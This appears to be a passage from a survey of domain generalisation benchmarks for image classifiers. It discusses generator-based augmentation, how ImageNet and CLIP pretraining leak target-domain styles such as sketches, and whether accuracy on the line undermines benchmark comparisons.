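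Augmentation can also help with differences other than style. On VLCS, where every domain consists of photographs, PAPT raised average accuracy from 61.95% to 73.37% with a ResNet-18, and plain generated photographs accounted for more than half of the gain. A generator is more broadly useful than edge maps because it has learned from many kinds of image and can supply new backgrounds and viewpoints as well as painted and pencil styles.

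*PAPT++*, the September 2026 successor to PAPT, uses Stable Diffusion v1.5 and also trains the generator to produce images that are hard for the current classifier to classify. It reports 65.4% on Office-Home, compared with 62.0% for PAPT and 54.5% for ERM (single-source, ResNet-50). It needs two further pretrained networks, one trained on human judgements of generated images and one that measures the variety of the generated images.

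The theory behind PAPT++ states its outside assumption unusually clearly. For each class $k$, let $\mathcal{B}_k$ be the set of image distributions that the generator can produce while staying close to its reference pictures of that class. Let $\rho_k$ be the distance from the real target distribution to the nearest member of this set, on a scale from 0 to 1. If $\pi_k$ is the share of class $k$ in the target and $L_{\max}$ the largest possible loss, then

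$$R_T \;\le\; \sum_k \pi_k \sup_{P\in\mathcal{B}_k} R_k(P) \;+\; L_{\max}\sum_k \pi_k\,\rho_k,$$

where $R_T$ is the average loss on the target and $R_k(P)$ the average loss on class $k$ under distribution $P$. Training on difficult generated images aims to reduce the left-hand sum. The right-hand sum depends on whether the generator can produce images like those in the target. If it can't, $\rho_k$ is close to 1 and the bound allows almost any loss. Without target images, nobody can measure $\rho_k$.

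A test on damaged images suggests that part of the benefit has little to do with domain shift. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on the undamaged photographs of CIFAR-10 and tested it on CIFAR-10-C. PAPT++ scored 90.4% against ERM's 75.9% at the mildest level of damage, and 69.5% against 59.9% at the most severe. The gain is larger where the shift is smaller, so the generated images probably made the classifier better at recognising the objects in general, which is a good reason to use them but isn't evidence of greater robustness to a change of domain.

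Using a generator is sensible for someone who needs a working classifier, since good ones are available and the task doesn't forbid outside knowledge. But it makes methods harder to compare. PAPT beats RandConv on PACS using both a new training procedure and a large amount of additional image data, so the result doesn't separate their effects. A fairer baseline would train ERM on the same number of images from the same generator, using ordinary prompts for photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The ablation takes a step towards this with plain photographs, which recover nearly half of PAPT's gain.

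## What pretraining has already shown the model

Pretraining gives the model information from many images outside the benchmark. This is similar to adding an image generator's pictures to the training set, but less visible because the information is already in the backbone's weights.

### Photographs as the only valid source

A network pretrained on ImageNet has already been trained on photographs. Efthymiadis and colleagues (2024) therefore accept only the photo domain of PACS and the real domain of Mini-DomainNet as sources for such a network. Pretraining and fine-tuning then use the same kind of image, and paintings, cartoons and sketches are all still new to the network.

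Many papers don't follow this rule. The experiments with PAPT and PAPT++, and those of Enomoto, use each domain in turn as the source, so their averages include accuracy on photographs, which is weak evidence of generalisation to a new domain.

The source data matter little when the target is photographs, as a multi-source experiment shows. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained only the last layer of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on the paintings, cartoons and sketches in PACS. The model classified 97.7% of the photographs correctly, compared with 97.4% when the whole network was fine-tuned. The pretrained features already distinguished dogs from guitars in photographs, so the last layer only had to learn from the artwork which features go with which of the seven class names.

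The photo-only rule assumes that ImageNet contains hardly any art. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) checked this with a program that separates natural images from *renditions*, the paper's word for drawings, paintings, graphics and the like. The program labelled between 0.4% and 1.2% of ImageNet's training images as renditions, depending on how strict it was. That is 5,000 to 15,000 pictures, compared with only 2,048 paintings in PACS. But ResNet-50s trained on a filtered ImageNet with only natural images were about as accurate on renditions as those trained on the unfiltered version. The rule therefore seems safe for ImageNet weights.

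DomainNet's real domain is a less clean source. Mayilvahanan and colleagues labelled 1,000 of its images by hand and found 111 renditions and 53 ambiguous images. If the sample is typical, the domain contains about 19,000 renditions, all with class labels, so a model trained on it is not trained only on photographs. Their definition of a rendition depends on texture, so it includes a flat graphic of a guitar as well as a painting of one. It is unclear how much these images raise single-source scores on DomainNet, but they should help with the target domains that are supposed to be new to the model.

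### What ImageNet weights contribute

Yu and colleagues also compared *linear probing* with fine-tuning on other targets. Linear probing trains only the last layer, so it relies almost entirely on the pretrained features. Fine-tuning trains the whole network on the source images. If target accuracy came mainly from the source images, fine-tuning should do much better. The comparison used ERM with multiple source domains and a ResNet-50 pretrained on labelled ImageNet images.

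| Target | Last layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| PACS, photo | 97.7 | 97.4 |
| PACS, art | 71.8 | 86.1 |
| PACS, cartoon | 53.8 | 80.4 |
| PACS, sketch | 45.9 | 77.1 |
| Office-Home, average | 67.9 | 65.5 |
| NICO++, average | 74.1 | 76.1 |
| DomainNet, real | 61.9 | 59.0 |
| DomainNet, quickdraw | 3.4 | 12.6 |

On Office-Home, fine-tuning the backbone on the source images makes it slightly worse on average. It helps by only two points on NICO++ but a great deal on drawings.

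Yu and colleagues also measured how far several target domains are from ImageNet, using the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of two image sets in a network's feature space. For the four Office-Home domains and the three kinds of art in PACS, linear probing does better relative to fine-tuning the closer a domain is to ImageNet, except that Office-Home's art and product domains are out of order.

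They conclude that supervised ImageNet weights leak information about the test domains. The results are good evidence that the pretrained features do most of the work on photographic targets. They don't measure the amount of leakage, though, because linear probing can win for other reasons. Fine-tuning on a small source set can overfit, and it can distort features that were already good, as Kumar and colleagues had shown in earlier work that Yu and colleagues cite. (Of course, the features must have been good for the target in the first place.)

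#### Weights learned without labels

They first recommend comparing methods using either random starting weights or *self-supervised* weights, which a network learns from images without category labels. One such procedure, MoCo-v2, trains a network to recognise two altered copies of an image as the same image. With a ResNet-50 pretrained this way, linear probing scored 43.4% on Office-Home and fine-tuning scored 57.3%. Linear probing also lost its advantage with a self-supervised vision transformer, but kept it with smaller or larger networks that had supervised weights.

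This is weaker evidence of reduced leakage than it looks. Self-supervised features usually need some fine-tuning before a single layer can separate the classes, so linear probing would do worse even if the pretraining data contained the same photographs. The pretraining data does contain photographs, and with the MoCo-v2 backbone frozen and the last layer trained on the three kinds of art in PACS, accuracy on photographs was still 91.9%. Self-supervised pretraining avoids ImageNet's labels, which helps because many of its classes overlap with those of the benchmarks, but it doesn't make photographs a new domain.

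Training from random weights completely avoids the problem of pretraining having already shown the model the target domain. According to Yu and colleagues, only DomainNet and NICO++ are large enough for training this way. Their DomainNet results, for a ResNet-50 trained on several source domains with empirical risk minimisation (ERM), show which target domains benefit from pretraining.

| DomainNet target | MoCo-v2 weights | Random weights | Difference |
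|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 54.8 | 42.9 | 11.9 |
| Painting | 46.5 | 37.2 | 9.3 |
| Sketch | 46.6 | 40.8 | 5.8 |
| Infograph | 17.5 | 12.5 | 5.0 |
| Clipart | 57.8 | 53.6 | 4.2 |
| Quickdraw | 12.7 | 12.8 | −0.1 |

On DomainNet, pretraining on photographs helps most with photographs, second most with paintings, and not at all with quickdraw. On NICO++, which consists entirely of photographs, it raises average accuracy from 49.1% to 71.1%. NICO++ also has less training data than DomainNet, so pretraining of any kind has more room to help. But the amount of data alone can't explain the pattern within DomainNet, which is what we would expect if part of the score measured how much a target domain looks like ImageNet.

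#### Do the rankings change?

Yu and colleagues re-ranked ten methods with the new starting weights. SWAD, which averages a network's weights over a stretch of training, came first every time. RSC, which suppresses the features a network relies on most, rose from seventh place to second with both kinds of self-supervised weights. Fishr, which makes the training gradients vary similarly across the source domains, fell from third to eighth with MoCo-v2.

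These changes in rank reflect small differences in accuracy. Fishr went from 0.6 points above ERM to 0.3 points below it. With the self-supervised vision transformer, the methods in second to seventh place are within 0.4 points of one another. SagNet's large fall may also be partly a copying error, because its four accuracies on Office-Home with MoCo-v2 average 61.2%, but the summary lists 59.2%. With the higher figure, SagNet would rank seventh instead of ninth. Besides different weights, the new rankings also use a different number of test domains and a smaller search for settings.

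Yu and colleagues also report that the ranking of methods with supervised weights has a correlation of 0.26 with the ranking from random weights, while the two rankings with self-supervised weights have correlations of 0.58 and 0.60 with it. With only ten methods, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level, so none of these three correlations is significant.

The effect of pretraining is clearer in the NICO++ accuracies than in the ranks. Mixup, which trains on blends of images, beats ERM by 9.7 points when training starts from random weights, by 1.4 with supervised ImageNet weights, and by 0.2 with the self-supervised transformer. Mixup may mostly prevent overfitting, which is a bigger problem for a network trained from scratch, but whatever the reason, strong pretrained weights almost hide a large difference between the two training methods.

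They also recommend testing each trained network on several domains, since it is harder to secretly tune settings to three targets than to one. On NICO++, with autumn, rock and dim as the targets, choosing settings by oracle selection instead of source validation gained 0.49 points when done for one target at a time and 0.10 when done for all three together. On another group of three NICO++ domains, the gain fell only from 1.26 to 0.72. Single-source tests already use several targets per network, provided that a paper doesn't pick separate settings for each target.

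### Duplicates and domain contamination in web data

CLIP's training images come from the web, which has many cartoons and sketches. The backbone has therefore probably trained on all the target domains in PACS and DomainNet, so no choice of source domain can satisfy the photo-only rule.

This can happen in two ways. In *sample contamination*, the pretraining data contain a test image or a near copy of one. In *domain contamination*, they contain other images in the same style, such as a pencil drawing of a giraffe that isn't in PACS. An earlier study by some of the same researchers removed near copies of the test images from CLIP's training data and found that CLIP still did well on drawings, which seemed to show that contamination didn't explain its performance. However, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of the images in that cleaned collection, more than 11 million,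 were still renditions.

#### How they filtered the data

They started from LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, in a version with near-duplicates removed that has about 200 million images.

1. One person labelled 19,000 random images as natural, rendition or ambiguous, at a rate of 750 to 1,000 an hour. Photographs and realistic computer graphics with fine texture counted as natural, and images with flat or simplified texture as renditions. Collages and other mixtures were ambiguous.
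2. The researchers used 13,000 of these images to train several domain classifiers, all built on a large CLIP model, and kept the rest for validation and testing.
3. They made the classifiers strict enough that 98% of the validation images they accepted were correct. The price was that the best one for natural images found only 41% of them, and the best one for renditions found 35%.
4. They applied these two classifiers to the whole collection. This produced LAION-Natural, with about 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with about 16 million.

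Labelling an image every four or five seconds invites mistakes, but when two more people relabelled the 3,000 test images, the majority agreed with the original label on 93% of them. The images in LAION-Natural that aren't clearly natural are a larger concern. If they make up 2% of the dataset, there are about a million of them, so the experiment may slightly understate the effect of removing renditions.

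The test sets also contain images from the wrong domain. In a hand-labelled sample, 10% of DomainNet's paintings and 13% of its infographics were natural images. The researchers also ran the strict classifiers on DomainNet and on ImageNet's variant test sets, and removed images that didn't clearly belong to their domain.

#### How far CLIP's accuracy falls

They then trained small CLIP models (ViT-B/32) from scratch, each on 57 million images. The next table gives average accuracy on the cleaned test sets, without fine-tuning on a source domain.

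| Training images | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random images from LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |

A model trained without renditions is less than half as accurate on renditions as one trained on random web images, though it is slightly more accurate on natural images. Replacing less than a quarter of the natural training images with renditions restores all the lost accuracy. The amount of training data is the same in each row, so dataset size can't explain the drop.

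The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Some objects are probably drawn more often than photographed, so removing renditions also changes how often the model trains on each class, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues didn't correct for this. But a large change in class frequencies should also have affected accuracy on photographs, which barely changed.

The fall looks smaller on the uncleaned test sets, from 40.7% to 22.0%, because some of the supposed renditions are photographs, which the photo-trained model does well on.

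The ratio between the two models' accuracies was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images. This suggests that collecting more photographs wouldn't close the gap, although the original CLIP was trained on 400 million images and the ratio may not hold up to that size. The model trained on natural images still reached 17.8%, which is far above chance because these test sets have hundreds of classes. Models trained on more photographs also needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. CLIP generalises from photographs to drawings, but much less than its usual scores suggest.

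### Leaving out one domain at a time

Removing every rendition is drastic, since in practice the web might lack one style but contain many others, and a model might learn enough from cartoons and paintings to handle sketches. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2025) tested this by training CLIP models from scratch on controlled data mixtures.

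Their base data were ImageNet photographs with captions, plus the real domain of DomainNet. They added drawings and paintings from some of DomainNet's other domains, keeping the total size similar. The test used 15 classes, including axe, banana and penguin, and the model had to choose among all 345 DomainNet classes. The table shows the accuracy of models with a ResNet-50 image encoder, averaged over three runs. The models in the last column were also trained on the test domain, including the 15 classes, so their accuracy is roughly the best achievable.

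| Test domain | Photographs only | Photographs and the four other domains | All domains, including the test classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipart | 20.3 | 27.4 | 36.6 |
| Infograph | 11.8 | 13.6 | 18.8 |
| Painting | 34.1 | 33.8 | 41.8 |
| Quickdraw | 0.8 | 4.8 | 51.5 |
| Sketch | 19.5 | 30.1 | 44.3 |

For clipart and sketch, adding the other domains closes a little over 40% of the gap between training on photographs alone and training on all domains. For paintings, adding them makes no difference. Paintings contain about as much detail as photographs, so cartoons and sketches may have little to add.

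Diversity helps when the added domains resemble the missing one. When Kempf and colleagues added domains one by one, clipart and paintings improved accuracy on sketches the most, while infographics and quickdraw did little or slightly reduced it. Sketches were the most useful addition for clipart. These results are evidence against the idea that a varied training set prepares a model for any new domain.

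Transfer to quickdraw can fail badly even when a model has trained on that style. In one setting, the model trained on quickdraw images of most classes, but on the remaining 15 classes only in other styles. It scored 50.7% on quickdraw images of the first group and 1.7% on quickdraw images of the other 15. Kempf and colleagues found that a similar model processes quickdraw images with rather different neurons from those it uses for the other domains, so what it learned about a class such as penguins from those domains helped little with quickdraw.

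#### Sketches of other things

Domain contamination doesn't require sketches of the test classes. Kempf and colleagues first added DomainNet sketches of the 330 classes outside the test to the training data. Accuracy on sketches of the 15 test classes was 28.1%, slightly lower than the 30.1% with no sketches at all. The model had probably learned that a sketch always shows one of those 330 classes, which were also possible answers in the test. When they instead added sketches of objects that were not possible answers, accuracy rose to 36.9%. So a model can gain about seven points on sketches of axes and penguins from sketches of unrelated objects, which a search for duplicate test images would not find.

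Web data have the same effect unintentionally. When Kempf and colleagues replaced the ImageNet photographs with CC12M, a collection of about 12 million captioned web images, the model that was supposed to see only photographs scored 48.3% on sketches, up from 19.6%. They report that CC12M contains many sketches and clipart images, which probably explains much of the increase, though its larger size may also have helped. Adding the other DomainNet domains then raised accuracy by only three points.

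### Images that pretraining had already matched to their labels

Knowing that sketches are in the pretraining data doesn't tell us which sketches a fine-tuned model will get right. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, looked for something that predicts this. All their main experiments are multi-source and use a CLIP model (ViT-B/16) pretrained on LAION-400M.

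They first compared each test image with the most similar image in LAION, the pretraining data, which was sometimes an exact copy. Test images with closer matches were a little easier for the fine-tuned models, but the effect was weak. A close match may not help if its caption doesn't name the object. For example, CLIP learns little about the word "giraffe" from a photo of a giraffe captioned "our holiday in Kenya".

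So they measured how well CLIP had connected the image to its label. CLIP turns both images and text into lists of numbers. For an image $I$ and the text $T$ "a photo of a giraffe", the *alignment score* is

$$\frac{\langle f_I(I),\, f_T(T)\rangle}{\|f_I(I)\|\,\|f_T(T)\|},$$

the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Teterwak and colleagues calculated this with the correct label, before any fine-tuning. Their *alignment hypothesis* is that a model will do well on an image after fine-tuning if and only if its alignment score was high beforehand. Accuracy did rise steeply with the score, from almost zero for the lowest scores to nearly 100% for the highest.

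They used the score to split the test images of five datasets. They discarded images below 0.15, because too many had wrong labels, and images above 0.4, which often had the name of the object written on them. Images between 0.15 and 0.21 became the *out-of-pretraining* part, and those between 0.21 and 0.4 became the *in-pretraining* part. The names are a little misleading, since the score measures what the model learned about an image, not whether a similar one was in LAION.

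In the table, "no fine-tuning" means CLIP classifies images using the class names, without any source data. CLIPood keeps the fine-tuned weights close to the original ones, MIRO keeps the features close to the original ones, and MPA averages the weights over the course of training. The last column shows a model trained on images from every domain, including the target.

| Dataset and part | No fine-tuning | ERM | CLIPood | MIRO + MPA | Trained on target too |
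|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, in | 98.5 | 87.1 | 97.7 | 98.1 | 97.8 |
| PACS, out | 81.4 | 76.9 | 87.2 | 87.8 | 92.9 |
| Office-Home, in | 88.9 | 78.1 | 90.9 | 90.7 | 88.5 |
| Office-Home, out | 48.1 | 42.9 | 63.9 | 60.0 | 61.9 |
| DomainNet, in | 74.9 | 63.1 | 78.9 | 78.2 | 81.6 |
| DomainNet, out | 26.3 | 22.3 | 33.9 | 33.1 | 48.8 |
| Five datasets, in | 79.0 | 71.1 | 84.7 | 84.1 | 91.0 |
| Five datasets, out | 48.1 | 47.0 | 57.1 | 57.2 | 75.8 |

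ERM, or ordinary training on labelled source images, does worse than no fine-tuning in every row because it makes CLIP forget more than it learns. The methods that beat ERM mostly work by limiting this forgetting. Even CLIPood introduced more errors than it corrected on PACS. Among the in-pretraining images, it corrected 70 of CLIP's mistakes and introduced 179 new ones.

Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods exploit pretraining and fail to learn new features that generalise. The table supports the first claim better than the second. CLIPood's accuracy is 27.6 points lower on the out-of-pretraining images, but the model trained on the target also loses 15.2 points there, so more than half of the fall could be because those images, which tend to show small objects in busy scenes, are harder. On Office-Home, CLIPood beats the target-trained model even on the out-of-pretraining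 part. CLIPood also improves on unmodified CLIP by more on the out-of-pretraining images (9.0 points on average) than on the in-pretraining ones (5.7 points). Some of this larger gain is expected, because the split groups together the images that CLIP found difficult, but fine-tuning evidently taught the model something about them.

Their experiment with random starting weights is also weaker evidence than they suggest. A ResNet-50 scored 7.6% on DomainNet, which they take as confirmation that the methods learn little from source data alone. But that network was probably undertrained, since Yu and colleagues got 33.3% from the same type of network with plain ERM, a higher learning rate than usual and 60,000 training steps.

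### Making CLIP forget

Son and colleagues (2025) studied how CLIP performs "in the wild", on data unlike anything it had trained on. Almost any public dataset might resemble something on the web, so besides the test on 33 datasets described earlier, they made CLIP unlearn DomainNet. This sharply reduced its accuracy on PACS sketches.

Unlearning needs far less computing power than training a new CLIP on filtered data, and it starts from the model people use. But it is cruder, since a model that has learned to treat sketches as noise may be worse at them than one that has never trained on a sketch. The filtered LAION experiments don't have this problem, and performance on renditions also fell sharply in them, so the two results together are fairly convincing.

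### How close the datasets are to their ceiling

The unsplit results of Teterwak and colleagues (2024), obtained with CLIP ViT-B/16, show how much room for improvement large pretrained models leave on three of the datasets. Every column except the first gives multi-source results.

| Dataset | No fine-tuning | ERM | Best method | Trained on target too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 97.0 | 85.2 | 97.2 | 97.2 |
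| Office-Home | 85.4 | 75.0 | 88.3 | 86.2 |
| DomainNet | 59.5 | 50.5 | 63.6 | 70.4 |

PACS is close to saturated for models of this kind. They still misclassify about 280 of its 9,991 images, some presumably because of bad labels, and the best method gains 0.2 points over using no method.

On Office-Home, the best methods now score higher than the model trained on the target domain. That model is a poor upper bound, though, because plain fine-tuning makes it forget useful features too. The error rate on Office-Home is 11.7%, and perhaps 1% to 6% of the labels are wrong, so some improvement is still possible. But much of the remaining error may come from pictures of a desk that have several correct answers.

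DomainNet is not saturated at 63.6%, because the target-trained model shows that at least seven more points are possible. A score of 100% isn't realistic, since some of the missing 36 points were lost on doodles that no one could recognise.

Yu and colleagues (2023) report a best multi-source average of 80.8% on NICO++, using SWAD with a self-supervised vision transformer. Zhang and colleagues had reached 89.3% with a ResNet-50 trained on the target domains. The two experiments differ in backbone and protocol, but the gap of more than eight points suggests that NICO++ still had room for improvement then.

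Backbones have become stronger since these experiments, so PACS in particular must now be closer to its maximum accuracy. Researchers working on single-source generalisation rarely notice this because most of them still use a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. With that backbone and photographs as the source, the better methods reach about 65% on the other three PACS domains. CLIP, in the ViT-B/32 version that Son and colleagues tested, averages 91.7% on the same three domains without training on any PACS photographs. How close PACS is to being solved therefore depends on which pretraining the rules allow.

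### Does leakage matter to the user?

A museum that wants to sort its drawings needs correct labels, and for that purpose it does not matter whether CLIP has already trained on drawings. The web is a good place to learn what drawings look like. The definition of single-source generalisation does not forbid pretraining, and there is no good reason to train a deployed system from random weights just to avoid earlier exposure to the target domain. Yu and colleagues agree that anyone whose aim is accuracy should use the strongest weights available, and they restrict their recommendations to experiments meant to compare how well methods generalise from source to target.

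This view is right about the museum, but leakage undermines the inference from a PACS score to accuracy on other domains. If CLIP does well on sketches because it trained on millions of renditions, then 97% on PACS is no reason to expect high accuracy on images that are rare on the web, such as the wildlife-camera photographs in Terra Incognita. In the experiments of Teterwak and colleagues, CLIP without fine-tuning scored 33.2% on that dataset and the best method scored 58.5%, compared with 92.4% for a model trained on the target as well. The same may well be true of images from a hospital or a factory.

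Leakage can also mislead someone choosing a training method, since a method may look good only because it preserves what the backbone learned in pretraining. Preserving that is often the best approach with a CLIP backbone. But for kinds of images that no pretrained backbone handles well, there is little to preserve, and a different method may be better. Papers could make the difference visible by reporting the accuracy of the unmodified pretrained model, or of a linear probe on it, next to their method's result. Either takes very little compute compared with training the method.

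## Whether target accuracy says more than source accuracy

On many datasets, networks that are more accurate on new source images are also more accurate on target images, and the relation is regular enough to predict one accuracy from the other. Researchers call this *accuracy on the line*. Where it holds, a method can gain many points on the target just by being a better classifier in general, so target accuracy alone doesn't show whether the method is also more robust.

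### The line and the distance above it

The line only appears after a change of scale. A classifier with 60% accuracy can gain ten points but one with 95% can't, so a plot of raw accuracies usually curves. The *probit* transform stretches both ends of the scale. It replaces an accuracy $A$ with $\Phi^{-1}(A)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so that 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The *logit*, $\log\frac{A}{1-A}$, does much the same. Accuracy on the line means that

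$$\Phi^{-1}\big(A_T(h)\big) \approx a + b\,\Phi^{-1}\big(A_S(h)\big)$$

for many different classifiers $h$ with the same $a$ and $b$, where $A_S$ is accuracy on source images held back from training.

*Effective robustness* is the difference between a classifier's target accuracy and the accuracy that the line predicts:

$$\rho(h) = A_T(h) - \Phi\Big(a + b\,\Phi^{-1}\big(A_S(h)\big)\Big).$$

Suppose a line fitted to many ordinary networks has $a = -1$ and $b = 1$, and someone then tests two new methods.

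| Classifier | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Predicted by the line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90.0 | 61.1 | 61.1 | 0 |
| Method A | 95.0 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 0 |
| Method B | 90.0 | 68.0 | 61.1 | 6.9 |

Method A gains about 13 points on the target but has no effective robustness. Any other change that raised source accuracy to 95%, such as a larger backbone, should have produced the same gain. Method B gains less, but source accuracy does not predict its improvement. A is the better choice for someone who needs a classifier today, but B is the one to study for ways to make networks less sensitive to a change of domain.

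### How closely networks follow the line

Taori, Dave and colleagues introduced effective robustness in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including artificial damage and natural changes such as newly collected photographs. Most techniques meant to improve robustness gave little or no effective robustness to the natural changes. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, which helped in several cases, though much of the drop in accuracy remained.

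A year later, *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) examined whether the pattern held on more kinds of data, with over 3,000 trained models and 100,000 test evaluations. The table gives some of the results, where $R^2$ is the share of the variation in transformed target accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Source | Target | $R^2$ | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 (newly collected images) | 0.997 | 1,060 |
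| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 (images from ImageNet) | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | The same regions, 2016–2018 | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam, pretrained networks | New camera sites | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam, networks trained from scratch | New camera sites | 0.536 | 63 |

On CIFAR-10, old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as deep networks. Changing the settings, stopping training early or using as little as 1% of the training images only moved a model along the line. Theory doesn't require a pattern nearly this regular, because bounds like the one Zhang and colleagues proved for NICO++ only limit how far apart the two accuracies can be.

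The clearest exception to the linear relation between source and target accuracy was Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from several hospitals. Models with 95% accuracy on the source hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on a new hospital. Averaging ten training runs per model didn't remove this variation. Strong augmentation reduced it, but ImageNet pretraining did not. The relation was also weak for some artificial image corruptions, notably Gaussian noise, and for a version of iWildCam with a different split.

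On CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, networks pretrained on ImageNet fell on the same line relating source to target accuracy as networks trained from scratch, but on iWildCam they fell on a different one. A network's effective robustness therefore depends on which networks are used to fit the line. None of these targets were paintings or drawings, so the near-perfect fits seen here may not hold for PACS.

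### When a benchmark can reward stable features

Many specialised methods try to make a network ignore cues whose relation to the label changes between domains. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) note in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that results on domain generalisation benchmarks have cast doubt on the hope that such methods, often based on causal reasoning, lead to robust classifiers. ERM, which uses any cue that helps on the source, often performs just as well.

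Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the target data can make a benchmark misspecified as a test of robustness to unstable cues. If a cue that helps in the source also helps in the target, a network that uses it scores higher on both, and one that has learned to ignore it loses accuracy.

A small example, simpler than their theorem, shows when ignoring a cue pays off. Suppose there are two equally common classes and each image offers two cues, shape and background. Each cue has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. In the source, both cues point to the correct class with an average strength of 1. In the target, shape keeps this strength but the background has strength $r$. A classifier gives the cues weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, scaled so that $w_1^2 + w_2^2 = 1$. Its accuracies are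 then

$$A_S = \Phi(w_1 + w_2), \qquad A_T = \Phi(w_1 + r\,w_2).$$

ERM weights the two cues equally because this gives the highest source accuracy, 92.1%. A shape-only classifier has an accuracy of 84.1% in both domains.

| Strength of background in the target, $r$ | Target accuracy with both cues | Target accuracy with shape only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.1 | 84.1 |
| 0.7 | 88.5 | 84.1 |
| 0.41 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
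| 0 | 76.0 | 84.1 |
| −1 | 50.0 | 84.1 |

The two classifiers tie at $r = \sqrt2 - 1$, or about 0.41. If the background loses more than 59% of its strength in the target, the classifier that ignores it is better, even if the background still points to the right class.

Salaudeen and two colleagues had already given such a condition in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*. The non-causal correlation must reverse in the target or become weak enough relative to the noise. The 2025 paper derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on unstable cues, and shows that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold.

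Colored MNIST meets this condition because the relation between colour and label reverses in one of its three domains. According to *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022), baseline methods have high accuracy on the other two domains and low accuracy on that one. Averaging accuracy over all three hides much of this failure.

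#### The audit of existing datasets

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues then checked datasets from DomainBed and from WILDS, a collection of distribution shifts that occur in real applications. They judged most of the datasets misspecified because they showed accuracy on the line, and only a few passed. For new benchmarks, they suggest looking for natural interventions such as a pandemic, presumably because a sudden change can break correlations that are otherwise stable.

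Stanford HAI's article *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A network that detects the tube could do well at any hospital where most such patients have one, but miss the condition in untreated patients. The benchmark can't reveal this problem if its target images come from another hospital where most of these patients also have tubes.

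This argument is convincing, but the line is an imperfect test for misspecification because it depends on which models are plotted. In the example above, let $r = 0$ and suppose the networks all weight the two cues equally and differ only in how strongly they detect them. A network that detects both cues $k$ times as strongly has transformed accuracies of $k\sqrt2$ on the source and $k/\sqrt2$ on the target, so all these networks lie exactly on a line with slope ½. But a network with $k = 1$ that ignored the background would score 84.1% on the target, 15 points above the line.

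A benchmark can reward a method for ignoring an unstable cue even when its plot of target accuracy against source accuracy is a perfect line, if none of the plotted networks ignores that cue. What the audit can detect therefore depends on how varied its models are. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which a more diverse choice of models revealed other patterns on some real datasets.

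### The line in PACS, Office-Home, DomainNet and NICO++

Of the four benchmarks, PACS has the best measurement of how source accuracy relates to target accuracy. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues trained 2,804 networks on photographs, paintings and cartoons together and tested them on sketches. The networks varied in architecture, settings and starting weights, and only some were pretrained. The correlation between transformed source and target accuracy was 0.81, which corresponds to an $R^2$ of about 0.66. The trend is clear, but a linear fit leaves about a third of the variation in transformed sketch accuracy unexplained.

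In the single-source comparison of six methods on PACS by Efthymiadis and colleagues, source validation accuracy had a weak negative correlation with target accuracy. The two results are compatible, because a correlation shrinks when the models being compared have similar source accuracy. If the networks covered only a quarter of the original range of transformed source accuracy, with the same line and the same scatter around it, the correlation would fall from 0.81 to 0.33. With six methods, a correlation that weak could easily come out negative by chance. Source accuracy may therefore help to distinguish poor networks from good ones without helping to choose among the good ones, which is usually the comparison needed in a paper on a new method.

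Effective robustness is also hard to calculate on PACS when photographs are the only source. On the 167 validation photographs, a network that makes two mistakes has a probit-transformed accuracy of 2.26, and one that makes a single mistake has 2.51. If the line has a slope of 1 and target accuracy is near 60%, that one photograph changes the predicted target accuracy by about ten points. A network that makes no mistakes has an infinite probit. Researchers would need a larger set of source photographs to measure the distance from the line.

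Plots of target accuracy against source accuracy differ between pairs of domains. The points form a rising line for DomainNet's clipart and sketches. They form a horizontal line for its infographics and quickdraw images, where target accuracy is about the same whatever the source accuracy. They form a vertical line for the sketches and photographs in PACS, where networks with similar source accuracies have widely different target accuracies.

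The evidence for Office-Home is limited. *Vision Based Machine Learning Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (2023) reports that target accuracy tends to follow validation accuracy on PACS and Office-Home. But on PACS, ResNet-50 had clearly higher target accuracy than InceptionV3, although their validation accuracy was almost the same, at around 90%. A comparison of a few networks can't establish how closely target accuracy follows validation accuracy.

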